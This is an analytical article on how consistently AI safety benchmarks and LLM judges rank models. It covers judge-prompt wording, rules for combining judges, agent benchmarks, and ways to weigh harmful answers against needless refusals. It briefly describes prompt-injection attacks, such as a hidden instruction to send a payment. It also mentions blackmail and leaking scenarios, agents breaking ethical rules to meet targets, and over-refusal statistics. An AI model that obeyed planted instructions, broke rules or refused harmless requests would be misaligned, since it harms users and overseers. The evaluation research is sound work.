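A model that ranks well on fraud in one benchmark will probably rank well on fraud in another. This is much less true of privacy. A model's privacy rank predicts how it does on other harms in the same benchmark better than it predicts how it does on privacy in another benchmark. A buyer who wants the model that best protects personal data could therefore choose a different model depending on the benchmark.

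Only four of the ten types passed the test, and the widest margin, for fraud, was only 0.029. High correlations in both columns may mean that the benchmarks agree about harmful requests in general and measure little that is specific to fraud. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so differences in the prompts may also partly explain the low figure for privacy. They treat this analysis as exploratory.

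One kind of prompt that divided the scorers most concerns ways of learning people's private details from leaked data or security cameras. Some scorers count a general explanation as unsafe, while others count a response as unsafe only if it gives usable instructions. Scorers may agree more easily about fraud because a usable plan for a scam is fairly easy to recognize.

The same contrast appears when only the judge model changes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) used six judge models to assess responses from GPT-4o-mini. The judges' safety verdicts differed less on violence and similar harms than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. Since one model wrote all the responses, the study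 cannot show whether these disagreements would change how models rank.

### Twelve wordings of one prompt

Zhang isolated the effect of the judge's instructions by writing 12 prompts and keeping the judge model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), the responses and the definition of harm fixed. Six prompts told the judge to break each response into claims and check them one by one, and six asked for a single overall assessment. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona, which made four combinations with three versions each.

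Changing the wording of the judge prompt moved DeepSeek V3's harmful rate from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 points. The average swing for the six models was 13.4 points, though GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1. Most of the variation came from differences that Zhang had intended to be superficial. DeepSeek V3's rate was 17.8% when the system instruction was to "perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness" and 35.1% when it was to "decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

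Copyright was the category most sensitive to the wording of the judge's prompt, with a swing of 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and the judge flagged no harassment responses under any prompt. Copyright makes up a quarter of the behaviours, so it could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the average rate across the six models moved. The wording mainly affected contested cases, such as paraphrases of protected text. Without copyright, the benchmark would probably have given much steadier scores.

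The rankings moved less than the scores. Four of the 12 prompts show the difference:

| Judge prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, persona, version 1 | 15.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Overall, no persona, version 3 | 37.5% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 17.5% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| Claims, persona, version 2 | 13.3% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
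| Overall, persona, version 2 | 23.0% | 12.9% | 13.1% | 7.0% | 3.9% | 0.3% |

DeepSeek V3's rate rises by 22 points between the first two prompts, but no models swap ranks. The only change in the ranking is that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 are no longer tied. The last two prompts produce smaller shifts, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swap ranks.

The average Kendall's tau is 0.89 because few pairs of models changed relative order. Only two of the 15 pairs strictly reverse anywhere in Zhang's table, and both include Claude Sonnet 4.6, once with GLM-5 and once with Kimi K2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether it treated its own responses differently.

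Zhang reports a reversal rate of 83.6% for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is the share of resampled benchmarks in which at least two of the 12 prompts ordered the pair differently. Adding more prompts could not lower this share. One particular change of wording is much less likely to reverse the pair, since GLM-5 had the higher rate under nine of the 12 prompts.

In a second analysis, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74, or about two swapped pairs per comparison. This does not isolate the effect of the judge model, because each judge received different prompts. GLM-5 had the highest average harmful rate, 14.2%, but this does not show that it was the harshest judge. It had received all the version 3 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had averaged about 17% on those same prompts.

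### Why a large shift can leave the order unchanged

A simple model of a judge's errors explains how scores can move so far without reordering models. Let p be the share of a model's responses that are unsafe by the standard the evaluator intends. The judge catches a share t of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. The measured rate is then

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

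If t and f are the same for every model, and t is greater than f, the measured rate always rises with p. The judge may be harsh or lenient, but the order stays correct apart from sampling error. Suppose that 10% of A's responses and 15% of B's are unsafe, and that the judge catches 90% of the unsafe responses from each:

| Safe responses wrongly flagged | A, measured rate | B, measured rate |
|---|---|---|
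| 2% for both models | 10.8% | 15.2% |
| 10% for both models | 18.0% | 22.0% |
| 10% for A, 2% for B | 18.0% | 15.2% |

Making the judge harsher on both models raises both rates and preserves the order, but the order reverses if the judge is harsher only on A. This could happen if A tends to explain its refusals at length and the judge misclassifies the explanations as help.

Any change that puts all the models' rates through the same increasing function preserves their order, even if some rates move by more points than others, although the gaps between models may shrink. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a judge that disagreed with human labels on 14 of 200 responses and missed harm in 13 of those. The paper argues that such errors make a better training method's advantage look smaller than it is.

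Even a shift specific to one model reverses a ranking only if it is large enough and in the right direction. If A leads B because its rate is 5 points lower, the new judge must raise A's rate by over 5 points more than B's to reverse their order. In Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek V3 had the largest swing but was already the least safe model, so harsher prompts mostly widened the gap between it and the rest.

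GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were closer together. Averaged over the six claim-by-claim prompts, GLM-5's harmful rate was 3.8 points higher. With the six overall prompts, GLM-5's average rose by 2.2 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 5.9, so both averaged about 17%. Small differences in the wording of the prompt could then change which model ranked as safer.

Judges can also favour particular models. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models judged their own and one another's responses. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it was the judge and came last under the other four judges. On MindEval, which scores simulated mental-health support on qualities including safety, four of the five judges ranked the models identically, even though their scores for the lowest-ranked model ranged from 1.69 to 3.38 on a five-point scale.

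### Four ways to combine two judges

An evaluator who does not trust one judge can use two, but then needs a rule for disagreements. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Korean prompts that combine text and images. Its main results count a response as unsafe if either GPT-5 nano or Qwen3-235B flags it. The paper also rescores the responses under three other rules. For each rule, the table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) and the Kendall's tau between the resulting ranking and the main one, for prompts about Korean culture and about general risks.

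| A response is unsafe if | Cultural, ASR | Cultural, tau | General, ASR | General, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge flags it | 30.9% | – | 37.9% | – |
| GPT-5 nano flags it | 21.4% | 0.79 | 33.1% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-235B flags it | 23.3% | 0.85 | 24.0% | 0.52 |
| Both judges flag it | 13.8% | 0.85 | 19.2% | 0.52 |

On the cultural prompts, the average rate under the strictest rule is more than double the rate under the most lenient one, but the order of the models changes little. Kim and colleagues conclude that the rule affects only the scale of the scores, not the order, but their results for the general prompts do not support this. With 12 models there are 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.52 means about 16 pairs switch order. Only the top and bottom of the ranking were the same under all four rules.

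The judges disagreed on about 17% of responses to the cultural prompts and 19% to the general ones, so the amount of disagreement does not explain the difference. More likely, their disagreements on the general prompts fell more heavily on some models than on others. The tau of 0.94 is also less reassuring than it looks, because the main rule counts every response that GPT-5 nano flags, and those responses make up most of the total on the general prompts.

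Two examples suggest how two judges could favour different models. GPT-5 nano flagged a list of psychological techniques for manipulating the public, which Qwen3-235B classed as educational. Qwen3-235B flagged a comment mocking delivery workers protesting about safety, which GPT-5 nano accepted because it contained no instructions. A model that readily explains methods but avoids insults would score better with Qwen3-235B as the judge.

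Rankings were steadier on other benchmarks. For *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both judged 15,822 responses to Bengali prompts. The overall attack success rate was 53.6% with Claude as judge and 50.0% with Gemini, and Spearman's rho between the two judges' rankings of the tested models was 0.981. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle text and images, three judges gave different scores but ranked the models identically, and human raters agreed with the order.

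### What human labels can settle

When two judges rank models differently, their verdicts alone cannot show which ranking is better. Neither Khan and Hadfield-Menell nor Zhang compared their judges with human labels. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment has no "accuracy anchor", so the strictest of the 12 prompts could be the most accurate or the least.

Human labels can rule out some poor judges. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. A program that matched fixed phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B exceeded 90%. Kim and colleagues found 81.3% agreement between their judge and human annotators on 300 responses.

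A judge with high overall agreement can still rank models incorrectly if its errors are spread unevenly across them. *TAF-MED* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations, provides more direct evidence by comparing its judge's ranking of models with physicians' ranking. The judge flagged an unsafe response in 66.0% of conversations, and physicians flagged one in 70.5%. The two rankings had a Spearman's rho of 0.976, so the judge's errors were close to uniform across models.

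Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, ran 1,000 simulations in which they randomly flipped their judge's labels at rates based on its observed disagreement with people. The average rho with the original ranking was between 0.933 and 0.975. They note that this does not rule out systematic bias. Random flips tend to affect all models alike, whereas a judge that misreads one model's style makes the same mistake repeatedly.

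*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that judges do make such mistakes. It uses human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models, most of them produced under attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, HarmBench's own judge correctly labelled about 45% of one model's answers to direct requests and 58% of another's.

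These figures overstate how often judges err in ordinary use, because the sample contains only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. But they show that a judge's accuracy can depend on the model under test, which can reverse a ranking. Schwinn and colleagues also found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that a ranking is right.

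Zhang suggests collecting human labels for the responses that get different verdicts under different judge prompts. To settle whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher, annotators would need to label enough of these responses from each model to see whether the judge makes more mistakes on one model than the other. They would also need to agree on what counts as harmful. When three Korean researchers rated whether each prompt in a sample from KSAFE-MM was harmful, pairs of them agreed only 73.9% of the time on average.

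## Replacing one safety benchmark with another

Replacing a benchmark changes the prompts and usually the judge, scoring rule and harness too, whereas replacing only the judge relabels the same responses. The closest equivalent in optimization is changing the test suite. For example, MOEA/DD lost all its first places when the test problems were switched to inverted DTLZ. Both suites are valid, but each ranking applies to one kind of problem.

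Two safety benchmarks can also rank models differently without either being flawed, if they test different dangers. Different rankings are more worrying when both benchmarks test the same danger, because at least one may be measuring it badly.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 12 models available by May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. They used four benchmarks:

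| Benchmark | Situation | Unsafe result | Cases per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | A user asks for a harmful task, such as fraud | The agent carries it out | 50 |
| AgentDojo | A user asks for something harmless, but the data contains an attacker's instructions | The agent achieves the attacker's goal | 250 |
| InjecAgent | A tool returns text with hidden malicious instructions | The agent follows them | 50 |
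| ODCV-Bench | The agent can meet a performance target by breaking ethical or legal rules | The agent breaks them seriously enough | 78 to 80 |

AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions where an agent will read them. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks for their total spending in March 2022. In one of its attacks, the attacker hides an instruction to send a payment to a stranger. ODCV-Bench has no attacker. The agent is told to achieve a result in half of its cases and is only under pressure from a performance measure in the other half.

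These are the unsafe rates for six of the models:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 is the safest on ODCV-Bench but ties for last on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm score because limits on access to the model stopped the test.

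Other evidence supports Grok 4.20's poor result on AgentHarm. Microsoft found it less safe than other models that Microsoft sells directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and successful jailbreaks. The exact figure is much less certain, because xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, while Li and colleagues measured 74%. The two tests may have used different samples, judges or scoring rules. Grok 4.20 would still rank last at 30%, since the next-worst model scored 20%.

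### A column that may be upside down

The AgentDojo results are harder to believe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test prompt injection, but GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack on InjecAgent and essentially none on AgentDojo. One possible explanation is that the AgentDojo scores are reversed.

Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus a score called "security". Their task suites match a public version of the benchmark documented in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*. That documentation defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which measures the opposite. If the score counted successful attacks, subtracting it from one would reverse the ranking.

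Results for older models make this more plausible. In tests by Inspect Evals, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% against GPT-4o. xAI (2025) reported rates of 5% and 1% for the two versions of Grok 4.1, the predecessor of Grok 4.20. A best result of 40% among 12 newer models would be surprising.

There is also evidence against a reversal. xAI reported 33% for Grok 4.20, which is closer to the published 40% than to the 60% that a reversal would imply. Li and colleagues instead attribute the 100% rates to highly capable agents following every instruction, including the attacker's. They point out that four of the five AgentDojo suites rank the models similarly, but this does not settle the question because a reversed score would be just as consistent across suites.

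One clear reversal remains when AgentDojo is excluded. Llama 4 Maverick does much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on InjecAgent (42% against 0%) and much better on ODCV-Bench (16% against 45%). Both gaps exceed four standard errors if the two models' results are independent. The benchmarks test different risks, so both orderings can be correct. Llama 4 Maverick may do well on ODCV-Bench partly because it is less able to devise an unethical strategy.

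### What Kendall's W can show

Li and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for agreement among the four rankings, using the 11 models with complete results. The p-value supports their claim that the rankings are no more alike than random ones, but they misread W when they describe the rankings as essentially unrelated.

For m rankings without ties, W is related to the average Spearman's rho between pairs of rankings by

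average rho = (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

Unrelated rankings have an average rho of about zero, so W averages 1/m, or 0.25 for four rankings. A W of 0.10 gives an average rho of (0.4 − 1)/3 = −0.2. A W of zero would give −1/3, the lowest average rho possible for four rankings.

This −0.2 is not good evidence of a trade-off either. If the rankings were random, W would be 0.10 or higher about 94% of the time. But a high p-value does not prove that agreement is absent. With only 11 models and four rankings, the test could easily miss a modest but real agreement, because W would have to exceed about 0.46 (an average rho of 0.28) to be significant at the 5% level.

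InjecAgent weakens the test further because it barely distinguishes between these models. Ten of the 11 have an attack success rate of zero, and only one of 50 attacks succeeded against the other, Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues had already chosen the stronger of the benchmark's two attack settings because the weaker one produced rates near zero for most models.

The treatment of ties also affects W. If tied models get the average of their ranks, the published scores give a W of about 0.19 with the standard correction for ties, not 0.10. The average rho is then about −0.1, so there is still no evidence of agreement, but much of the apparent opposition disappears.

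The direction of the AgentDojo column matters far more. If the published scores run the wrong way, correcting them makes Grok 4.20 the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks, raises W to about 0.56 and lowers the p-value to about 0.01. More than half of the spread in the models' total ranks would then come from Grok 4.20 alone, so the benchmarks would agree much less about the other 10 models than that W suggests. The correction would also change the sign of the strongest correlation between two benchmarks, which is a Kendall's tau of −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench in the published results. Its p-value of 0.016 is not significant after correction for six comparisons.

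The study therefore shows that particular models can swap ranks between benchmarks, but it is weak evidence about how much agent benchmarks agree in general.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues, whose audit supplied the R-Judge scores discussed earlier, ran three benchmarks on the same 18 models from 2024 and 2025. Their results include a robust reversal. Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18, at 0.89, while GPT-4.1-nano scores 0.42. On InjecAgent, GPT-4.1-nano ranks first and Llama-3.1-8B ranks second from last.

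Llama-3.1-8B gave valid outputs on only 116 of the 300 InjecAgent cases, so its score could be misleading. But even if all its invalid outputs counted as safe, its resistance would be 73.7%, below GPT-4.1-nano's worst-case score of 77.7%. Llama-3.1-8B's lead on AgentHarm is harder to interpret, because failed attempts at harm count as safe there.

The choice of test cases is unlikely to explain why the three rankings differ. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's cases in half at random, the models ranked almost identically on both halves, with correlations of at least 0.96 after adjustment for the shorter tests. But they ran each model only once per benchmark, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs.

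Across 18 models, AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity were almost uncorrelated (Spearman's rho = +0.02). Earlier in the study, with seven models, rho was −0.64, which made it look as if models that refused harmful tasks were also prone to false alarms.

Seven models are too few to establish a correlation of this kind. Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models and found a rho of at least 0.5, positive or negative, in a quarter of them. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would produce values that large about as often.

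The result for 18 models shows that the trade-off was not a stable feature of the two benchmarks. It does not prove that they are unrelated, since rho ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out. Optimization researchers can reduce this sensitivity by running their algorithms on more problems, but safety researchers can only rank the models that exist, and models from the same developer may behave alike.

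### How much depends on the benchmark

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated how much of the variation in safety results comes from the choice of benchmark. The study tested six models from February 2026 on four benchmarks, covering social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), needless refusal (XSTest and OR-Bench combined) and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organize a model's work into several steps. The study scored 60,112 responses in total.

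| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model and benchmark in combination | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold and benchmark in combination | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model and scaffold in combination | 0.5% |

Most of the remaining 77.6% is variation among individual responses. The 15.1% reflects only that some benchmarks are harder than others. It doesn't show that benchmark choice determines the ranking, because a harder benchmark can lower every model's score without changing their order.

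Any reordering of models between benchmarks has to come from the 1.9% attributed to the combination of model and benchmark. This is slightly larger than the 1.5% attributed to overall differences between models, so a model's standing on one benchmark can differ considerably from its average standing. But the 1.9% overstates the reordering, because it also includes differences in how widely scores are spread on each benchmark, even when the order stays the same. Direct scores, for example, ranged over 6.6 points on BBQ and 38 points on sycophancy.

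The direct results show both agreement and disagreement between benchmarks. The BBQ and TruthfulQA scores here are based on 300 questions each, and the sycophancy scores on about 500. Higher is better for all scores.

| Model | BBQ | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | 98.3% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 92.7% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 42.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 69.0% | 11.0% |
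| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3% | 79.7% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% | 83.7% | 32.2% |

BBQ and TruthfulQA agree on the top three models but rank the other three in opposite order. The gaps among those three on BBQ are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 is first on all three benchmarks, though Gringras cautions that it was the main model used to build the testing software.

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the same study, stated that safety rankings "reverse completely" depending on the benchmark. It attributed 19.3% of the variance to the benchmark and put the reliability of any combined safety score at zero. The revised paper estimates this reliability at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences in the combined score fully reflect lasting differences between models. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so a combined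 score could be nearly useless or very good.

A ranking can also reverse on the same benchmark when the models run in a different scaffold. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has separate model calls answer them, and combines the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 on sycophancy by 49.0% to 42.5% when both answer directly, but trails by 32.2% to 45.8% under map-reduce.

Two evaluators using the same benchmark could also rank models in opposite orders if they use different answer formats. In a smaller experiment with 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% when the models chose from fixed answers. When they wrote their own answers, Claude Opus 4.6 led by 75.0% to 60.0%. Gringras scored the written answers with a judge model and the fixed choices automatically, so the scoring may account for part of the change.

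### When one benchmark can stand in for another

Wang and colleagues checked whether two tests of harmful compliance, AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, agree. AgentHarm's tasks require agents to use tools, while StrongREJECT's requests call for text answers. The researchers used 50 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT and presented each under three jailbreak templates.

They also compared the agent benchmarks with the fictional blackmail and leaking scenarios, and with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. To keep general knowledge from creating a false connection, they removed the part of each ranking that the models' MMLU and GPQA scores predicted, then correlated what was left.

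| Benchmark | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Completing ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | +0.72 | +0.13 | −0.23 |
| InjecAgent | +0.21 | +0.28 | +0.16 |
| R-Judge (specificity) | −0.11 | +0.37 | −0.09 |

Only the +0.72 estimate is statistically significant. It comes from 19 models, and its 95% interval, which accounts for similarities among models from the same developer, runs from +0.17 to +0.97. Two other models had no valid AgentHarm score. The estimate would stay between +0.46 and +0.78 whatever their scores, but with less favourable scores the interval would include zero.

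This is reasonable evidence that AgentHarm and StrongREJECT measure something in common, but not that AgentHarm measures safety in general, since its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks is weak. The other correlations in the table are too uncertain to rule out real connections, because a study of this size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more.

Wang and colleagues planned the same check for prompt injection, comparing InjecAgent with AgentDojo, but it remains open because only five models completed AgentDojo. These two benchmarks conflict in the results of Li and colleagues. That conflict is more suspicious than the one between AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, because a difference in the danger tested cannot easily explain it. Two benchmarks with the same label are not necessarily interchangeable, as the weak agreement on privacy found by Khan and Hadfield-Menell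 also suggests.

Two benchmarks that measure different dangers can rank models in different orders and both be correct. A company whose agent reads email from strangers has good reason to choose a model by its resistance to prompt injection, while one that offers a public chatbot has good reason to care more about harmful requests. Neither ranking measures safety in general. Llama 4 Maverick's 16% on ODCV-Bench is among the best results in its column, but a buyer who saw only that score would not know that hidden instructions hijacked the same model in 42% of the InjecAgent cases.

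## Combining harmful answers and needless refusals into one score

A program that refuses every request is useless, but it gets a perfect score on any benchmark that counts only harmful answers. Evaluators can detect this by also measuring over-refusal on harmless requests. Each model then has two scores, and evaluators must decide how much each score matters before they can rank the models.

Alongside their comparison of 12 models, Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour in May 2026. Of these, 24 report only unsafe behaviour, so they cannot distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses everything. Another 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them into one score, and one tests explicitly for over-refusal.

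Recent models still trade off harmful answers against needless refusals. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but over-refused more often. Neither model dominates the other on those tests. In September, Anthropic found the opposite pattern in Claude Mythos 5.1, which rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

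### A leaderboard with two scores

FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale AI, measures both harmful answers and needless refusals. It pairs 500 requests that could threaten national security or public safety with 500 harmless requests on similar topics. For each dangerous request, three judge models answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response, and the majority decides each answer. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refuses. Lower scores are better on both measures.

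The March 2026 version of Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025, gives both scores for 26 models from 2024 and 2025. Eight of them are non-dominated. Suppose an evaluator ranks the models by

w × risk + (1 − w) × over-refusal,

where w is the weight on risk, between 0 and 1. The last column shows the weights at which each model has the best score of all 26.

| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Values of w at which it wins |
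|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 | Above 0.82 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 | 0.33 to 0.52 |
| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04 | None |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 | 0.04 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.18 | 1.09 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 | Below 0.02 |

Each of six models ranks first at some weight, much as each of four solution sets had the largest hypervolume for some reference point. Two models swap ranks at the weight where their combined scores are equal. Compared with Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking), o3 is 2.05 points better on risk and 2.18 worse on over-refusal, so if w is the weight on risk, they tie when 2.05w = 2.18(1 − w), or w = 0.515. If the table contained only its first three models, Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) would rank first at every weight below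 0.515.

No model dominates o1, but o1 does not rank first under any weighting of the two scores. On a plot of those scores, o1 lies on the worse side of the straight line between Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) and Claude 4 Opus (thinking), so at least one of those two always has a better weighted mean.

A weight is easier to judge as a trade-off between the two scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wins only if removing one point of risk is worth accepting about 4.5 more points of over-refusal. The trade-off between individual answers also depends on how often people make dangerous requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the two scores are failure rates in everyday use. Equal weights then imply that one harmful answer is as bad as 999 needless refusals, and a weight of 0.82 implies nearly 4,500. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, calls equal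 weighting a neutral default, but here it's a strong assumption about how bad harmful answers are relative to needless refusals.

Raising the weight on risk far enough brings back the original problem. A program that refuses everything would score 0 for risk and 100 for over-refusal, and would beat all 26 models at any weight above 0.86. With that program included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would win only at weights between 0.82 and 0.86.

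### What the shared first place means

Scale AI ranks the models by risk alone and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 joint first. Their risk scores are 12.96 ± 2.34 and 16.01 ± 2.68, so the two ranges overlap. Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) ranks second, and its range starts at 15.35, just above the top of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range at 15.30. The table's ranks are consistent with placing one model below another only when their ranges do not overlap. A shared rank therefore shows only that the test did not clearly separate the models, not that they are equally safe.

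The switching weights are uncertain too. If o3's true risk score were one point higher, well within its margin of error, o3 would win only at weights between 0.67 and 0.77. With equal weights, Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) scores 11.65 and o3 scores 11.72, a gap too small to be meaningful. Scores also vary between versions of the benchmark. The original paper, *FORTRESS* (2025), gives o1 a risk score of 21.69, over two points worse than on the leaderboard.

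By September 2026, the chart on Scale AI's *Fortress* page showed risk scores for more than 50 models, including Muse Spark at 20.22 and Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking at 20.52. The table with over-refusal scores still covered the same 26 models. o3 kept the same risk score but ranked eighth in the chart because newer models had scored better. In October, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page gave the three lowest risk scores as 5.78, 8.24 and 9.48. Without over-refusal scores, these results cannot show whether the new leaders dominate the older models or just refuse more.

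### Other formulas for the same two scores

A weighted mean lets a strength make up for a weakness at a fixed rate. In *Libra-Leaderboard*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) wanted to reward balance when combining a model's capability score with its safety score, which already includes tests of over-refusal. They rejected the simple mean because it rewards improving one score while ignoring the other just as much as improving both. They also rejected the root mean square, which can reward a large gain on one score even when the other gets worse. They instead score a model by how close it comes to an ideal point, where both scores are perfect.

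These formulas also apply to FORTRESS. Here x is 100 minus the risk score and y is 100 minus the over-refusal score, so higher is better for both. The table also includes two other common formulas and the program that always refuses.

| Formula | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: (x + y)/2 | 83.0 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 50.0 |
| Root mean square: √((x² + y²)/2) | 83.1 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 70.7 |
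| Closeness to ideal: 100 − √(((100 − x)² + (100 − y)²)/2) | 82.5 | 87.5 | 86.7 | 29.3 |
| Geometric mean: √(xy) | 82.9 | 88.2 | 88.1 | 0.0 |
| Worst score: the smaller of x and y | 78.9 | 84.0 | 81.9 | 0.0 |

Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) wins under the first two formulas, while o3 wins under the other three. On distance, o3 wins because squaring gives large shortfalls more weight, and Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) has a larger maximum shortfall, its risk score of 18.06, than o3 does.

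The ranking by distance depends on where the ideal point is placed. Nobody knows the best pair of scores a model could achieve, so an evaluator might instead use the best values in the table, 12.96 for risk and 0.49 for over-refusal. Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) is then closer to the ideal point, at a distance of 7.0 compared with 7.6 for o3. If a new model with a risk score of 8.24 joined the table and the best over-refusal score stayed at 0.49, the ideal point would move and o3 would be closer again, at 10.4 compared with 10.9, even though neither model's scores had changed.

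Ranking by the worst score assumes that no strength can make up for a weakness. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a study of voting methods for benchmarks, contrasts this "egalitarian" approach with the "utilitarian" approach of adding up scores. The worst score also depends on how the scales compare. Risk is the worse score for 25 of the 26 FORTRESS models, so the result is almost a ranking by risk alone. If the evaluator counted each point of over-refusal three times, o3's worst score would become over-refusal, at 22.3 points, and Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) would rank first.

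The geometric mean is a compromise that lets a high score on one measure partly offset a low score on the other, but gives zero to any model that scores zero on either measure. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, tested geometric averaging, different weights and a different index structure. It found that these choices had an important effect on the results for a few countries, especially in the middle of the ranking.

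Arithmetic means are still used. The Risk Index described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of high-risk behaviour. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging several trained models into one, shows how such averages can hide a weakness. Its method ranked third of 11 on Llama models when the average excluded safety but first when it included safety, because a safety score of 75.6 offset a multilingual score of 31.9. The paper's safety tests used only harmful prompts, so it also ran 940 benign ones and averaged the refusal rate on harmful prompts with the compliance rate on benign ones.

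Refusals also affect capability rankings. When Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by deeplearning.ai, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One includes the older model's answers, and the other counts every refusal as a failure.

### When the weights hardly matter

Changing the weights does not always change the ranking much. *StoreBench* (2026) scores seven recent models on running an online store and combines business results, reliability and continuity. Of the 21 pairs of models, only one reversed across the three weightings tested:

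| Weights (business/reliability/continuity) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7/0.2/0.1 | 0.552 | 0.538 |
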